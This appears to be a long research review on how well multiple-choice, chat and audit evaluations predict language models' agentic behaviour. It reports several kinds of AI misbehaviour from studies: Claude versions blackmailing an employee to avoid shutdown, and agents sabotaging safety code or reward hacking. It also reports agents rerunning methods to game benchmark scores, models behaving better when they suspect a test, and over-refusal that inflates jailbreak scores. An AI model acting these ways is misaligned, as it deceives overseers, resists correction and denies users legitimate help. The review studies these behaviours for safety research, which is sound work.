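The model's statements about the charter hardly changed. In chat tests, the model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time recalled its clauses about equally well, mentioned it about as often, and were about as likely to say they preferred following rules to making a profit. A developer who interviewed both models would therefore have thought them equally faithful to the charter.

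In this case, the conversation results were misleading, and a short choice from a list revealed the change. This doesn't mean lists are better than free text in general. The chat questions were about what the model knew and valued, much like a questionnaire, and didn't require it to assign a crew. If a user had described two crews and asked for advice in plain language, the model might well have shown its preference for the cheaper one. Evaluations should therefore test the decision itself, whatever the answer format.

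The other 8,028 examples fit both rules, which also makes it less surprising that 164 examples could outweigh so many documents. After the change, "pick the cheapest crew" fit every example and the charter fit only 98% of them, so a model that learned the price rule learned correctly from its training data. Real training data also contain mistakes and conflicting examples, but perhaps no simple alternative rule that fits every example.

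The effect also depended on the method of later training. After supervised fine-tuning on the ambiguous examples, a Gemma model with charter documents was 34 percentage points more likely to follow the charter than a version without them. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of examples, without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points. When the model did reason in writing, it sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheapest crew.

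Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents could teach rules that the fine-tuning examples never demonstrated. They fine-tuned models on decisions that required five of the charter's seven clauses, then tested the models on the other two. The charter documents raised compliance with these two clauses from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, but only from 26% to 37% in a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. The gains were smaller when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples. Most of these experiments used a single training run per condition, and the dispatch task is much simpler than the situations developers worry about.

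### Documents that explain the reasons for a behavior

A related method, Model Spec Midtraining, trains a model before fine-tuning on documents about a model spec, which is a developer's description of how its models should behave and why. Li and colleagues, who introduced the method in 2026, reported that these documents can shape how a model generalizes from fine-tuning. In one experiment, the documents linked a liking for cream cheese either to affordability or to America, and fine-tuning then taught the model to favor cream cheese. If the method works, the same cheese examples should make one model care more about low prices and the other more about America.

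Baines and colleagues repeated this experiment on six models, as closely as the available data and code allowed. The documents clearly affected the models' answers, but often did so without the cheese examples. In three models, documents about America produced stronger pro-American sentiment without those examples than with them. In two models, the affordability documents had no effect beyond that of the cheese examples alone. So the documents could shift a model's opinions directly, but there was only weak evidence that they changed what it learned from fine-tuning. The replication measured opinions rather than actions, so it provides little evidence about how the method would perform on agentic tasks.

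The clearest success with agents comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which tested versions of Claude in fictional situations that tempt an AI agent to misbehave. In the best-known situation, the agent reads company emails and learns that an employee who is about to shut it down is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. Other situations let the agent sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

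The researchers trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about admirable AIs. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and neither the stories nor the constitution was about these test situations. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of constitution documents grew during reinforcement learning.

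Kutasov and colleagues also compared models trained on different amounts and mixtures of these documents. Models that gave better answers to open-ended questions about their values blackmailed less often, so their statements about themselves did predict their behavior. The dispatch experiment shows how this relationship can fail when a later intervention acts only on a particular decision, changing a model's actions without changing its statements.

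Anthropic's experiments with chat transcripts show that even training in a different format can change agentic behavior. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI agent resisting temptations very similar to those in the test reduced its average rate of misbehavior in three test situations only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also included careful ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of chats without tools, in which Claude advised users about their own ethical dilemmas, reduced the rate to about 1%.

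Most of the improvement came from the quality of the advice in the chats. Claude drafted each response and then rewrote it to match the relevant part of the constitution. Without the rewriting step, the misbehavior rate was 19%, barely below where it started. Both sets of chats had the same format and covered the same kinds of dilemma, but only the rewritten set had a large effect on what the model did with tools. This shows that a difference in format is not always the main obstacle.

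### Why the agentic results differ

OpenAI and Anthropic both trained models on documents about AI behavior, but the content differed. OpenAI's documents described an AI facing a specific choice and were closely modeled on the multiple-choice scenarios. Anthropic's described a whole character, and its stories narrated how an AI thinks through a situation and handles pressure. The failure of stories in the 6.9-billion-parameter models may not count against this explanation, because those models were far smaller, their stories had a different purpose, and the test scenarios closely matched the documents that the stories were compared with.

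The training that followed may matter even more. OpenAI deliberately left out safety training, and its reinforcement learning rewarded correct answers to math, coding and reasoning problems. In Anthropic's main test of persistence, reinforcement learning rewarded harmlessness, the same kind of behavior the documents described. The dispatch results suggest that documents are most likely to help when later training rewards the behavior they describe. In that work, the documents were effective when later examples were compatible with the charter, and mostly failed when even a few contradicted it.

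The tests also left different amounts of room for improvement. A blackmail rate of 65% can fall a long way, and blackmail was the only chat test on which training on OpenAI's aligned documents gave better results than training on its misaligned ones. An average over many agentic tests is much harder to change, especially when some of the results move in opposite directions, as they did here.

Anthropic compared its document-trained models with models that weren't trained on the documents, and did not report results for a version trained on documents about badly behaved AIs. In OpenAI's blackmail test, even training on misaligned documents led to better results than training on none. Some of the fall from 65% to 19% could therefore come from training on any text about AI ethics, rather than from the character that the constitution describes. This probably doesn't explain the whole fall, because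 in the chat experiments the rewritten advice worked much better than the first drafts on the same dilemmas. But those experiments used chats rather than documents, and nobody has yet trained a model on an equally detailed constitution for a bad character and then given it the same agentic tests.

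## Fine-tuning experiments that tested more than one format

Fine-tuning gives researchers more control than midtraining because they choose the exact answers a model learns to give. They can train a model in one format and test it in another, which tests transfer fairly directly.

### Training on answer letters alone

The narrowest training of this kind changes only the probabilities of the answer letters. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a Llama model with one billion parameters on multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. The aim was to make the model's answers as varied as the public's. For example, 53.8% of people called more spending on education a top priority and 3.9% said it should not happen, so the model had to learn to give those two letters the same probabilities. The training penalty for each question is

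L = −Σ P(v) log Q(v)

where P(v) is the share of people who chose option v and Q(v) is the model's probability for its letter. The penalty is smallest when Q matches P, and nothing the model might write after the letter affects it.

On new questions from the same surveys, training reduced the average distance between the model's answers and the public's from 0.22 to 0.13. This measure reflects both how much probability is in the wrong place and how far along the scale it would have to move. Jo then put eight open questions to the original and trained models and collected 100 replies to each. Jo read the replies without scoring them and saw no difference. Only two of the questions, on the death penalty and universal healthcare, were about politics, so a modest shift in the model's opinions could easily have gone unnoticed.

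There may also have been little difference to notice in the essays. Jo reduced the distance to 0.11 without any training by rescaling the original model's probabilities separately for each question, which makes a model more or less certain but can't change which option it ranks first. The fine-tuned model may likewise have learned mostly how evenly people are divided. If it used to give one side of an issue 95% and now gives it 60%, it still favors that side, and its essays might well read the same.

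The letter training also lowered the model's accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in nearly all of the 15 subjects that Jo reports. So the effect spread to unrelated subjects in the same format, but not visibly to free text. When Jo instead trained the model on short written answers from the game show *Family Feud*, its free-text replies became shorter, and its jokes stopped before the punchline.

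### Training on statements or on actions

*Large Language Models Often Say One Thing and Do Another* (2025) introduced the Words and Deeds Consistency Test, which pairs questions about what a model thinks with questions about what it would do in a matching situation. The pairs cover opinions, values and the application of theories. Training models on either type of question had a weak and unpredictable effect on their answers to the other type.

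The researchers take this as support for their hypothesis that the knowledge behind a model's words and the knowledge behind its deeds are not in a single shared space. The result doesn't establish that, because a model with one store of knowledge could show the same pattern if each round of training changed only how it answers one kind of question.

The "deeds" are also answers to written questions, so the experiment doesn't compare short answers with actions that use tools. It is stronger evidence that training a model on a general statement may not change its answers about specific cases. A model could learn to say that advisers should correct their clients' mistakes without becoming any more likely to recommend the median to Dana. Conversely, in the dispatch experiment, training on 164 examples changed a model's decisions but hardly changed what it said about its charter.

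### Training toward several benchmarks at once

The strongest evidence that gains from fine-tuning can carry over comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, a 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner in the Anthropic Fellows Program. For each of ten failures, including sycophancy, deception and power seeking, they chose a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that showed it. Five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to reduce each failure for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them, with about 30 minutes of training per attempt. They could see their scores but not the test questions.

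Each failure had three to five benchmarks. The score on a benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that training achieved:

closed = (score after − score before) / (1 − score before)

A model that goes from 0.60 to 0.80 has closed half the gap to 1.00. The agents tried to maximize the geometric mean of these shares, which for two benchmarks is the square root of their product, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above 0. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none on the other scores 0, while a method that closes 40% on both scores 0.40. An ordinary average would rate them equally.

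For all ten failures, the method with the highest score also improved a benchmark the agents had never worked on. Some of these held-out benchmarks were quite different from the originals. For sycophancy, the agents worked on single-reply benchmarks, including ELEPHANT, and the held-out test was the part of SYCON Bench in which a user keeps pressing a false assumption over several turns. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in text it is processing, the held-out test had the model use tools. Others were much closer to the originals, such as the power-seeking test, which used new games from a collection the agents had already worked on.

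The researchers then ran open-ended audits of one, three or five turns with Petri, a tool in which one language model invents a scenario and holds a conversation with the model under test. A judge model rates the worst behavior in the conversation from 1 to 10, with 10 being the worst. The trained models did better than the originals in almost every combination of type of failure and conversation length, as did models up to 4.7 times larger trained with the same methods. The audits are a cleaner test than the held-out benchmark because the researchers used the benchmark to decide which method to audit, but did not use Petri scores to select anything.

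This is good evidence that benchmark gains can carry over to conversation, but it doesn't test multiple choice alone. Some of the benchmarks compare the log-probabilities of prepared answers or check an answer by a fixed rule. In others, a judge model grades free text or a whole conversation. The agents often had to improve several kinds of score together, so they were often training for free text too. The study doesn't show how a method would do in the audits if the agents had worked only on the log-probability benchmarks.

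The training also made the models worse at following detailed instructions for all ten failures, by about 10 to 12 percentage points for half of them. These drops were within the margin of error that the researchers allowed, but a drop in all ten cases is unlikely to be chance. The researchers did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training, which erased some of the effects of document-based training.

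### Training toward a single benchmark

In the same study, the results depended heavily on using several benchmarks. When the agents working on prompt injection had only one benchmark to improve, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on it. On the other two benchmarks from the original set, the method closed 2.0% and −11.9% of the gap, meaning the model got worse on the second.

The researchers repeated this on a larger scale with jailbreaks. Three teams of eight agents each worked on a different benchmark.

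| Benchmark the team worked on | Gap closed by a typical agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

Almost none of this carried over to other scores. The researchers tested each team's best method on three scores the team had not worked on: two measures of resistance to jailbreaks and the share of harmless requests the model still answered. For every team, one of these scores rose, two fell, and the average change was within 0.03 of zero.

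Format can't be the main reason, because these benchmarks all grade free-text responses to harmful requests, not multiple-choice answers. A free-text score can be as misleading as a multiple-choice score once researchers train a model to improve it.

Refusing more requests of every kind can raise a jailbreak score. On HarmBench, methods that made the model refuse too many harmless requests closed 80.1% of the gap, compared with 28.6% for methods that passed the researchers' check for over-refusal. The over-refusing methods would have looked best on the jailbreak score alone. In the worst case, the model answered only 6% of harmless requests.

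The training method also affected how much gains on one sycophancy test carried over to another. In a separate experiment on sycophancy, the researchers limited the agents to supervised fine-tuning. The best methods closed about 40% of the gap on a benchmark of biased feedback but only 1% to 2% on ELEPHANT. Without the limit, the best method closed 68% of the gap on the biased-feedback benchmark and 33% on ELEPHANT. That method steered a copy of the model away from sycophancy and then trained the model to imitate the copy.

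### How well the benchmark score predicted the audit

For deception and prompt injection, Chen, Wen and Kirchner also audited weaker methods to see whether a higher benchmark score meant better behavior in conversation. They ranked the methods that had a positive score and hadn't badly damaged the model's abilities, then ran 100 three-turn audits on each of four of them. The table gives the average Petri scores, where lower is better.

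| Method's rank by benchmark score | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Around the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Top | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Benchmark scores separated poor methods from decent ones well but were much less useful for choosing among the better half. On prompt injection, a middling method achieved 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the best, and on deception the two were too close to distinguish. The researchers treat this weaker relationship among the better methods as an open question because they audited only four methods for each of two failures.

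Luck may explain part of it. The agents tried about 150 methods per failure, and the highest of 150 noisy scores will usually overstate how good the method is. A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these cases the agent had rerun the same method in the hope that noise would give it a better score.

The weakest deception method, at the bottom of the table, slightly improved the benchmark score but made the model's behavior in the audits significantly worse than before training. A small gain in a trait score is therefore not good evidence that the model's behavior in conversation changed in the same direction.

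Benchmark scores could also fail to predict which of two good methods would do better in the audits. In two further runs, the agents had to propose methods that a judge model considered surprising. For sycophancy, the winning method beat the ordinary one on the benchmarks but did worse in the audits, barely improving on no training. For power seeking, the two methods scored about the same on the benchmarks, but the surprising one was far safer in the audits.

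### Chat training that left agentic behavior unchanged

A free-text test can also miss what a model does with tools. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code for safety research. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for broad harmful behavior that follows from narrow training.

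The researchers then gave the model ordinary safety training, using reinforcement learning from human feedback on chat prompts. Afterwards it behaved well in tests that resembled those chats but still misbehaved in agentic tasks. A developer who tested it only in conversation would have thought the training had worked.

This seems to conflict with *Teaching Claude Why*, where training on chats did improve agentic behavior, but mostly because of carefully written ethical advice. The models had also learned different things beforehand. MacDiarmid and colleagues' model had picked up its bad behavior while doing agentic coding, and ordinary chat prompts gave it no examples of behaving differently there. More varied safety training did help, which is consistent with the benefit of using several benchmarks.

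### Probabilities and written replies in emergent misalignment

Researchers often produce emergent misalignment by fine-tuning a model on bad advice in a single field. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They measured the results both by probability and in free text.

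For the probability measure, they took prompts that each had a prepared harmful reply and a prepared safe one. They averaged the log-probability of the tokens in each reply and subtracted:

S = average for the harmful reply − average for the safe reply

If S is 0.1, a typical token of the harmful reply is about 1.11 (e^0.1) times as probable as a typical token of the safe reply. In the free-text test, the models wrote their own replies, and a judge model counted those that were coherent but clearly misaligned.

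The training affected both measures. On ten held-out prompts, S rose by about 0.29 on average in all three models. On 168 other prompts outside the training subjects, between 27% and 35% of the models' written replies were misaligned. Tice and colleagues had also found that training on harmful advice shifted both multiple-choice and free-text answers.

Haseeb and Tahir then tried to reverse the effect. For each model, they identified five attention heads that seemed to contribute to the misalignment and replaced their output with that of the original Qwen model. The table shows the results on nine prompts. The figures for S come from replacing only the three heads that all three models had in common.

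| Training data | S, before | S, after | Misaligned replies, before | Misaligned replies, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | −0.009 | −0.066 | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Finance | 0.013 | −0.107 | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Sports | −0.022 | −0.122 | 41.7% | 11.1% |

Both measures fell in every model. The finance model changed most on both, followed by the sports model and then the medical one. This matching order is encouraging for transfer, though two measures would rank three models in the same order by chance one time in six. On one of the nine prompts, S moved in the wrong direction in all three models.

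S would be useless for forecasting how often a model misbehaves. Before the intervention, S was almost exactly zero in all three models, yet their rates of misaligned replies ranged from 39% to 51%. In the finance model, S dropped by only 0.12 while the rate of misaligned replies fell by 38 percentage points. The medical model had written all the prepared replies, so they may also have suited it better than the other models. Because these are full written replies rather than lettered options, this comparison is closer to free text than a multiple-choice probe would be.

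The required format of a written reply can change the result. *The Devil in the Details* (Dickson, 2025) found that open models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers 0.96% of the time when they had to reply in JSON, a structured data format, and 0.42% of the time when they replied in ordinary prose.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) introduced EMERGE, a large benchmark that measures changes in eight behaviors, including deception, sycophancy and discrimination. Its software can compare the probabilities of two lettered answers, but the published results use only free text, so they don't compare the two formats.

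Those results are still useful here because they show how closely two free-text tests agree. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 datasets, then tested the 104 resulting models on EMERGE and on the eight general questions that most researchers use to detect emergent misalignment. The rate of misaligned answers to the eight questions correlated strongly with the average change on EMERGE (rank correlation 0.84).

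The rate on the eight questions was a much poorer guide to which behaviors had changed. EMERGE expresses each change as a share of the largest increase possible. Among pairs of models with the same rate, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on this scale in at least one behavior. Models trained on insecure code had a rate of zero, but their discrimination score had risen by 0.18 on average. The comparison is slightly uneven because the researchers did not ask the models the eight questions before fine-tuning.

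If a multiple-choice probe of deception shows a change but a general free-text test does not, the difference in format may not be the cause, because two free-text tests could differ in the same way.

### Forecasting a multiple-choice outcome

Some researchers now use multiple-choice scores as the outcome to be predicted. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked whether they could tell from a dataset, before any training, that it would make a model more sycophantic, deceptive or otherwise misaligned. They fine-tuned 17 models on up to 32 datasets and measured 16 failures, each with 200 multiple-choice questions that had one misaligned option. In a sycophancy question, for example, a user proposes to put all their savings into high-risk investments, and the misaligned option is to call this an excellent strategy.

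The researchers' best forecasting system predicted changes in multiple-choice answers. Given one case in which a failure had clearly increased and one in which it had not, it assigned the higher probability to the right case about 80% of the time. The researchers call multiple-choice answers a proxy for open-ended behavior, acknowledge that the results may not transfer, and suggest that future work base the outcomes on behavioral audits.

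They did run one set of audits, as part of a test of whether the forecasts could help clean up training data. They took 1,000 ordinary chatbot conversations, removed the ones their system flagged as risky, and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the rest. In multiple choice, training on the full set raised misaligned answers by an average of 1.28 percentage points, compared with 1.17 for the filtered set. In Petri audits of up to 30 turns, the average scores were 2.95 for the full set and 2.91 for the filtered set, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

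This doesn't validate the multiple-choice outcome, but it isn't evidence against it either, because filtering had improved the multiple-choice score by only 0.11 percentage points. The researchers regard shifts of around 0.5 points as too small to matter for behavior. Deleting the same number of conversations at random did better, with an increase of only 0.73 points. Filtering therefore produced almost no multiple-choice change that could have carried over to the audits.

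Filtering had a larger effect when the researchers mixed in sycophantic business advice as 10% of the data. It then cut the increase in misaligned multiple-choice answers by 26% in one model and 59% in another, but the researchers did not report audits of those models. It would be even more useful to audit the models fine-tuned entirely on sycophantic or deceptive examples alongside those trained on harmless examples. This would show whether the datasets that shift multiple-choice answers most also worsen behavior in conversation most.

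## Evidence from deployed systems and from models that notice tests

Nearly all the behavior described so far occurred in tests that researchers set up. A conversation with a simulated user is closer to real use than a multiple-choice question, but real users may bring problems that nobody thought to include. Developers can look for such problems by comparing a model's test results with its behavior after release. They also have to check whether the model behaves differently because it recognizes the test.

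### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 25, 2025, and began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the updated model as flattering users, validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

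OpenAI checked the update in several ways before release. Offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed datasets, covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety evaluations mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. Expert testers talked to the model. In an A/B test, a small number of users tried it while OpenAI tracked their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between paired replies and how they used the product. The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the trial users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive user results.

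None of the evaluations in the release process tracked sycophancy, so the episode doesn't show whether a multiple-choice sycophancy score would have caught the problem. The Perez items measure agreement with a stated opinion, and a model could become much more willing to validate someone's anger without agreeing with more users on questions of philosophy.

The failure of the user trial is more instructive, because it was the check closest to real use. If a model praises Dana's 20 years as a letting agent and tells her that the mean is the best figure for a typical rent, she may well give it a thumbs-up. The training had the same weakness, because OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' approval is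 therefore a poor measure of sycophancy, since sycophancy is partly a way of winning approval.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

A production evaluation measures a model's behavior on conversations from real use. Suppose Dana argued about rents with an older version of ChatGPT and allowed OpenAI to use her data. Researchers remove identifying details and delete everything after one of her messages. A new model writes the next reply, and a judge model checks it for particular kinds of misbehavior. If the researchers sample conversations at random, they can use the share of bad replies to forecast how often users will see that misbehavior after release.

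The deception test that OpenAI used after midtraining also had models continue real conversations, but only conversations likely to elicit deception. Such a test can be used to compare models, but not to predict how often they will deceive ordinary users.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested random sampling on four releases in the GPT-5 series, using about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehavior before looking at the rates after release. They measured error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. The median error across the releases was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast of either 15 or 6.7 is wrong by that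 factor.

In 12 of the 13 cases where a behavior's real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts also correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7 cases, about what would be expected by chance. Both tests grade free text and start from real prompts. The main difference is that the forecasts use a random sample of prompts, while the existing test uses prompts selected for difficulty. A developer who replaces multiple choice with free text but keeps using only difficult prompts could therefore still misjudge the effect of a change to the model.

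The much simpler forecast that rates would stay the same as the previous model's was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues' forecasts were more accurate than this in only 11 of the 20 categories, and no better on average. Their advantage was in categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and they did better in 8 of those 11 categories. The strong correlation between forecast and real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale) is also less impressive because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others, and the previous model's rates would reflect that too.

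The worst error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. To find out why, the researchers had GPT-5.4 rewrite replies in its own real conversations. Because the model and the conversations matched real use, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment, such as tools that responded differently. The simulated environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

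### Which conversations and which failures

These forecasts apply only to the kind of traffic the researchers sampled, which was ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data. The sample left out temporary chats, business accounts, programmers' direct access to the models and any conversation with an attached file. Dana's conversation about her script would probably not qualify. The method also replaces only one reply, so it can't show how a user would have responded to the new model over later turns. However, early experiments with several turns did not clearly improve the forecasts.

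Rare failures are a harder problem. If a failure occurs in a share q of conversations and researchers sample n of them, the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

A sample of 100,000 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a failure that occurs 3 times in 100,000. If the failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of including one. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its experiments at about one in 200,000 messages and still relies on deliberately difficult tests for rarer dangers.

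Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of about three. The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most connected to agentic work, such as lying about tools, than for the other categories. Sycophancy, the trait that OpenAI missed in 2025, is not among the 19 categories they list. The closest is emotional reliance, so even these results provide little direct evidence about sycophancy.

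Sheahan and Carroll also ranked models from several companies by how often a judge model found anything misaligned in their WildChat replies. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, an auditing tool that generates its own scenarios, the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.97). This is surprising because many WildChat conversations are short and mundane, while Petri tests for serious misbehavior. The researchers suggest that both scores may reflect a model's general quality and safety. Scores on the two tests also followed a similar trend over time, which would make the rankings more alike. Like other matching rankings, this one doesn't establish transfer. The match is also slightly uncertain because the researchers had to infer some model names in the Petri results from release dates.

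Behavior in real use also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehavior varied more while one model was in use than between successive models. Changes to the system prompt may explain some of this variation, but a single score from before release can't match a rate that keeps changing.

### Sycophantic advice and people's decisions

We could accurately forecast how often a model is sycophantic and still not know how much harm the sycophancy does. Conlon and Schwardmann tested how sycophancy affects people's decisions, using 1,500 participants and 30 tasks, such as choosing investments, forecasting the stock market and dividing money with another person. Each participant did ten tasks. They first said which way they were leaning, then decided either alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

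The researchers measured the gap between the average choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Suppose that, without a chatbot, people leaning toward generosity give away $6 and the others give $2, a gap of $4. If sycophantic advice pushes people further the way they were already leaning, the gap should grow. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82.3% expected this.

The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic by the researchers' ratings. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that opposed it. But the gap between the two groups shrank by 0.22 standard deviations. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the difference in mentions rose to 59 points and the gap between the groups shrank less, though it was not significantly larger than among people who decided alone.

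A developer who saw only the first chatbot's ratings would therefore have predicted the wrong effect on users. But the change in ratings did predict the direction of the change in decisions, since more sycophancy made people's decisions converge less. Decisions also tended to converge less on tasks where the chatbot's first reply was more supportive. The chatbot probably made decisions converge despite its flattery because even slanted advice contains useful information. The ordinary chatbot made people more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, and users may partly discount its flattery because they expect it.

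This is some of the most encouraging evidence that a change in measured sycophancy can matter outside a test, though the measure was a rating of whole conversations rather than a multiple-choice score. The change was also much larger than the usual differences between models. When the researchers sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, the average model was about as sycophantic as their ordinary chatbot, and their more sycophantic version was far more sycophantic than what companies were selling. A smaller change might have had no detectable effect on decisions.

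Participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, which seems to conflict with the GPT-4o trial. But the GPT-4o update changed several things at once, so its trial users may have liked something other than the flattery. The experiment is also weak evidence about the update's worst effects, because splitting money with a stranger is very different from asking for advice while angry or distressed.

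### How noticing a test can distort a score

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. In a November 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) put the rate at 1% to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. A year later, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and found that the model considered whether it might be in an evaluation in 96% of cases, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). These figures come from different models and tests, so they don't form a precise trend. A model that considers the possibility also may not believe it or act on it.

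If a model does act on it, a trait score mixes two kinds of behavior. Let a be the share of items on which the model suspects a test, s the rate of sycophancy when it suspects one, and u the rate when it doesn't. The overall rate is

a × s + (1 − a) × u

Suppose a model gives Dana the sycophantic answer 20% of the time when it suspects a test and 60% of the time otherwise. It suspects a test on half of the multiple-choice items but in only 5% of ordinary conversations. The invented figures below show what three interventions would do.

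| Intervention | Sycophancy on the probe | Sycophancy in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 58% |
| The model suspects a test on 95% of probe items | 22% | 58% |
| The model is never sycophantic when it suspects a test | 30% | 57% |
| Both rates of sycophancy fall by half | 20% | 29% |

The first and third interventions look almost the same on the probe, but only the third helps users. The first could happen by accident, without the model planning to deceive anyone. For example, a developer could train the model on many items that resemble the probe, so that it learned to recognize them. Rewarding good answers on test-like questions could produce the same pattern by teaching the model how to answer that kind of question.

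### Studies that changed what the model believed

The 96% figure measures only awareness, not its effect on behavior. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2 received a high score for awareness, which meant that a reviewer using tools to read the model's internal activity had connected the awareness to a concrete choice. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed those choices. The model's behavior in ordinary use would be worse than the audits suggest if awareness made it behave better, but might be better if awareness made it strangely cautious.

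To find out whether awareness of being tested changes behavior, researchers have to vary that awareness while keeping the task the same. In the experiments that Hobbhahn described, removing awareness increased covert harmful behavior and adding it reduced such behavior. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a coding task that tempts models to cheat and added one line telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice ran this in a couple of days on a single, very obvious trap and calls it very tentative, but the drop for Fable 5.2 is large. The difference between the two versions also suggests that an awareness check on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

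Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found a gap in the other direction, with all six models doing worse in tests than in real use. They gave agents long tasks in which a warning, restriction or obstacle came up, and compared their decisions with similar ones in real use. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling them a purpose for the evaluation shifted their success rates substantially, in one direction if the purpose was correct and in the opposite direction if it was incorrect. The models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning also tended to have the largest gaps between tests and real use, though this result is only an association.

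So a model's guess about what a test rewards may matter more than whether the model notices the test. The purpose of a multiple-choice probe is often easy to guess. Song and colleagues found that models recognize the trait behind a personality questionnaire item, and the trait behind a sycophancy item with a user's opinion and two lettered answers is not much harder to recognize. An agent in a long task may guess wrong about what researchers want and do worse as a result. On a short trait item, a model will more often guess right, which would make its score look better than its ordinary behavior.

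### Whether multiple-choice items are easier to notice

Williams and colleagues made the closest comparison between exam-style questions and realistic conversations. They had GPT-5.2 respond in real conversations, replayed conversations and several standard tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 then read each transcript and judged whether it came from a test. They also checked for "metagaming", the model's unprompted reasoning about oversight.

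| Material | Judged to be a test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Math contest questions | 99.9% | 1.5% |
| OpenAI's private question-answering test | 98.9% | 0.8% |
| SWE-Bench (coding tasks) | 100% | 29% |
| Scheming scenarios | 99.99% | 62% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 76% |

The model often cited exam-style wording as its reason for judging something a test, which suggests it would easily spot multiple-choice items. But it recognized the coding tasks and scheming scenarios just as reliably, so removing the answer options would not be enough to hide a test. Replaying real conversations did largely hide the test, making the replies nearly indistinguishable from those in real use.

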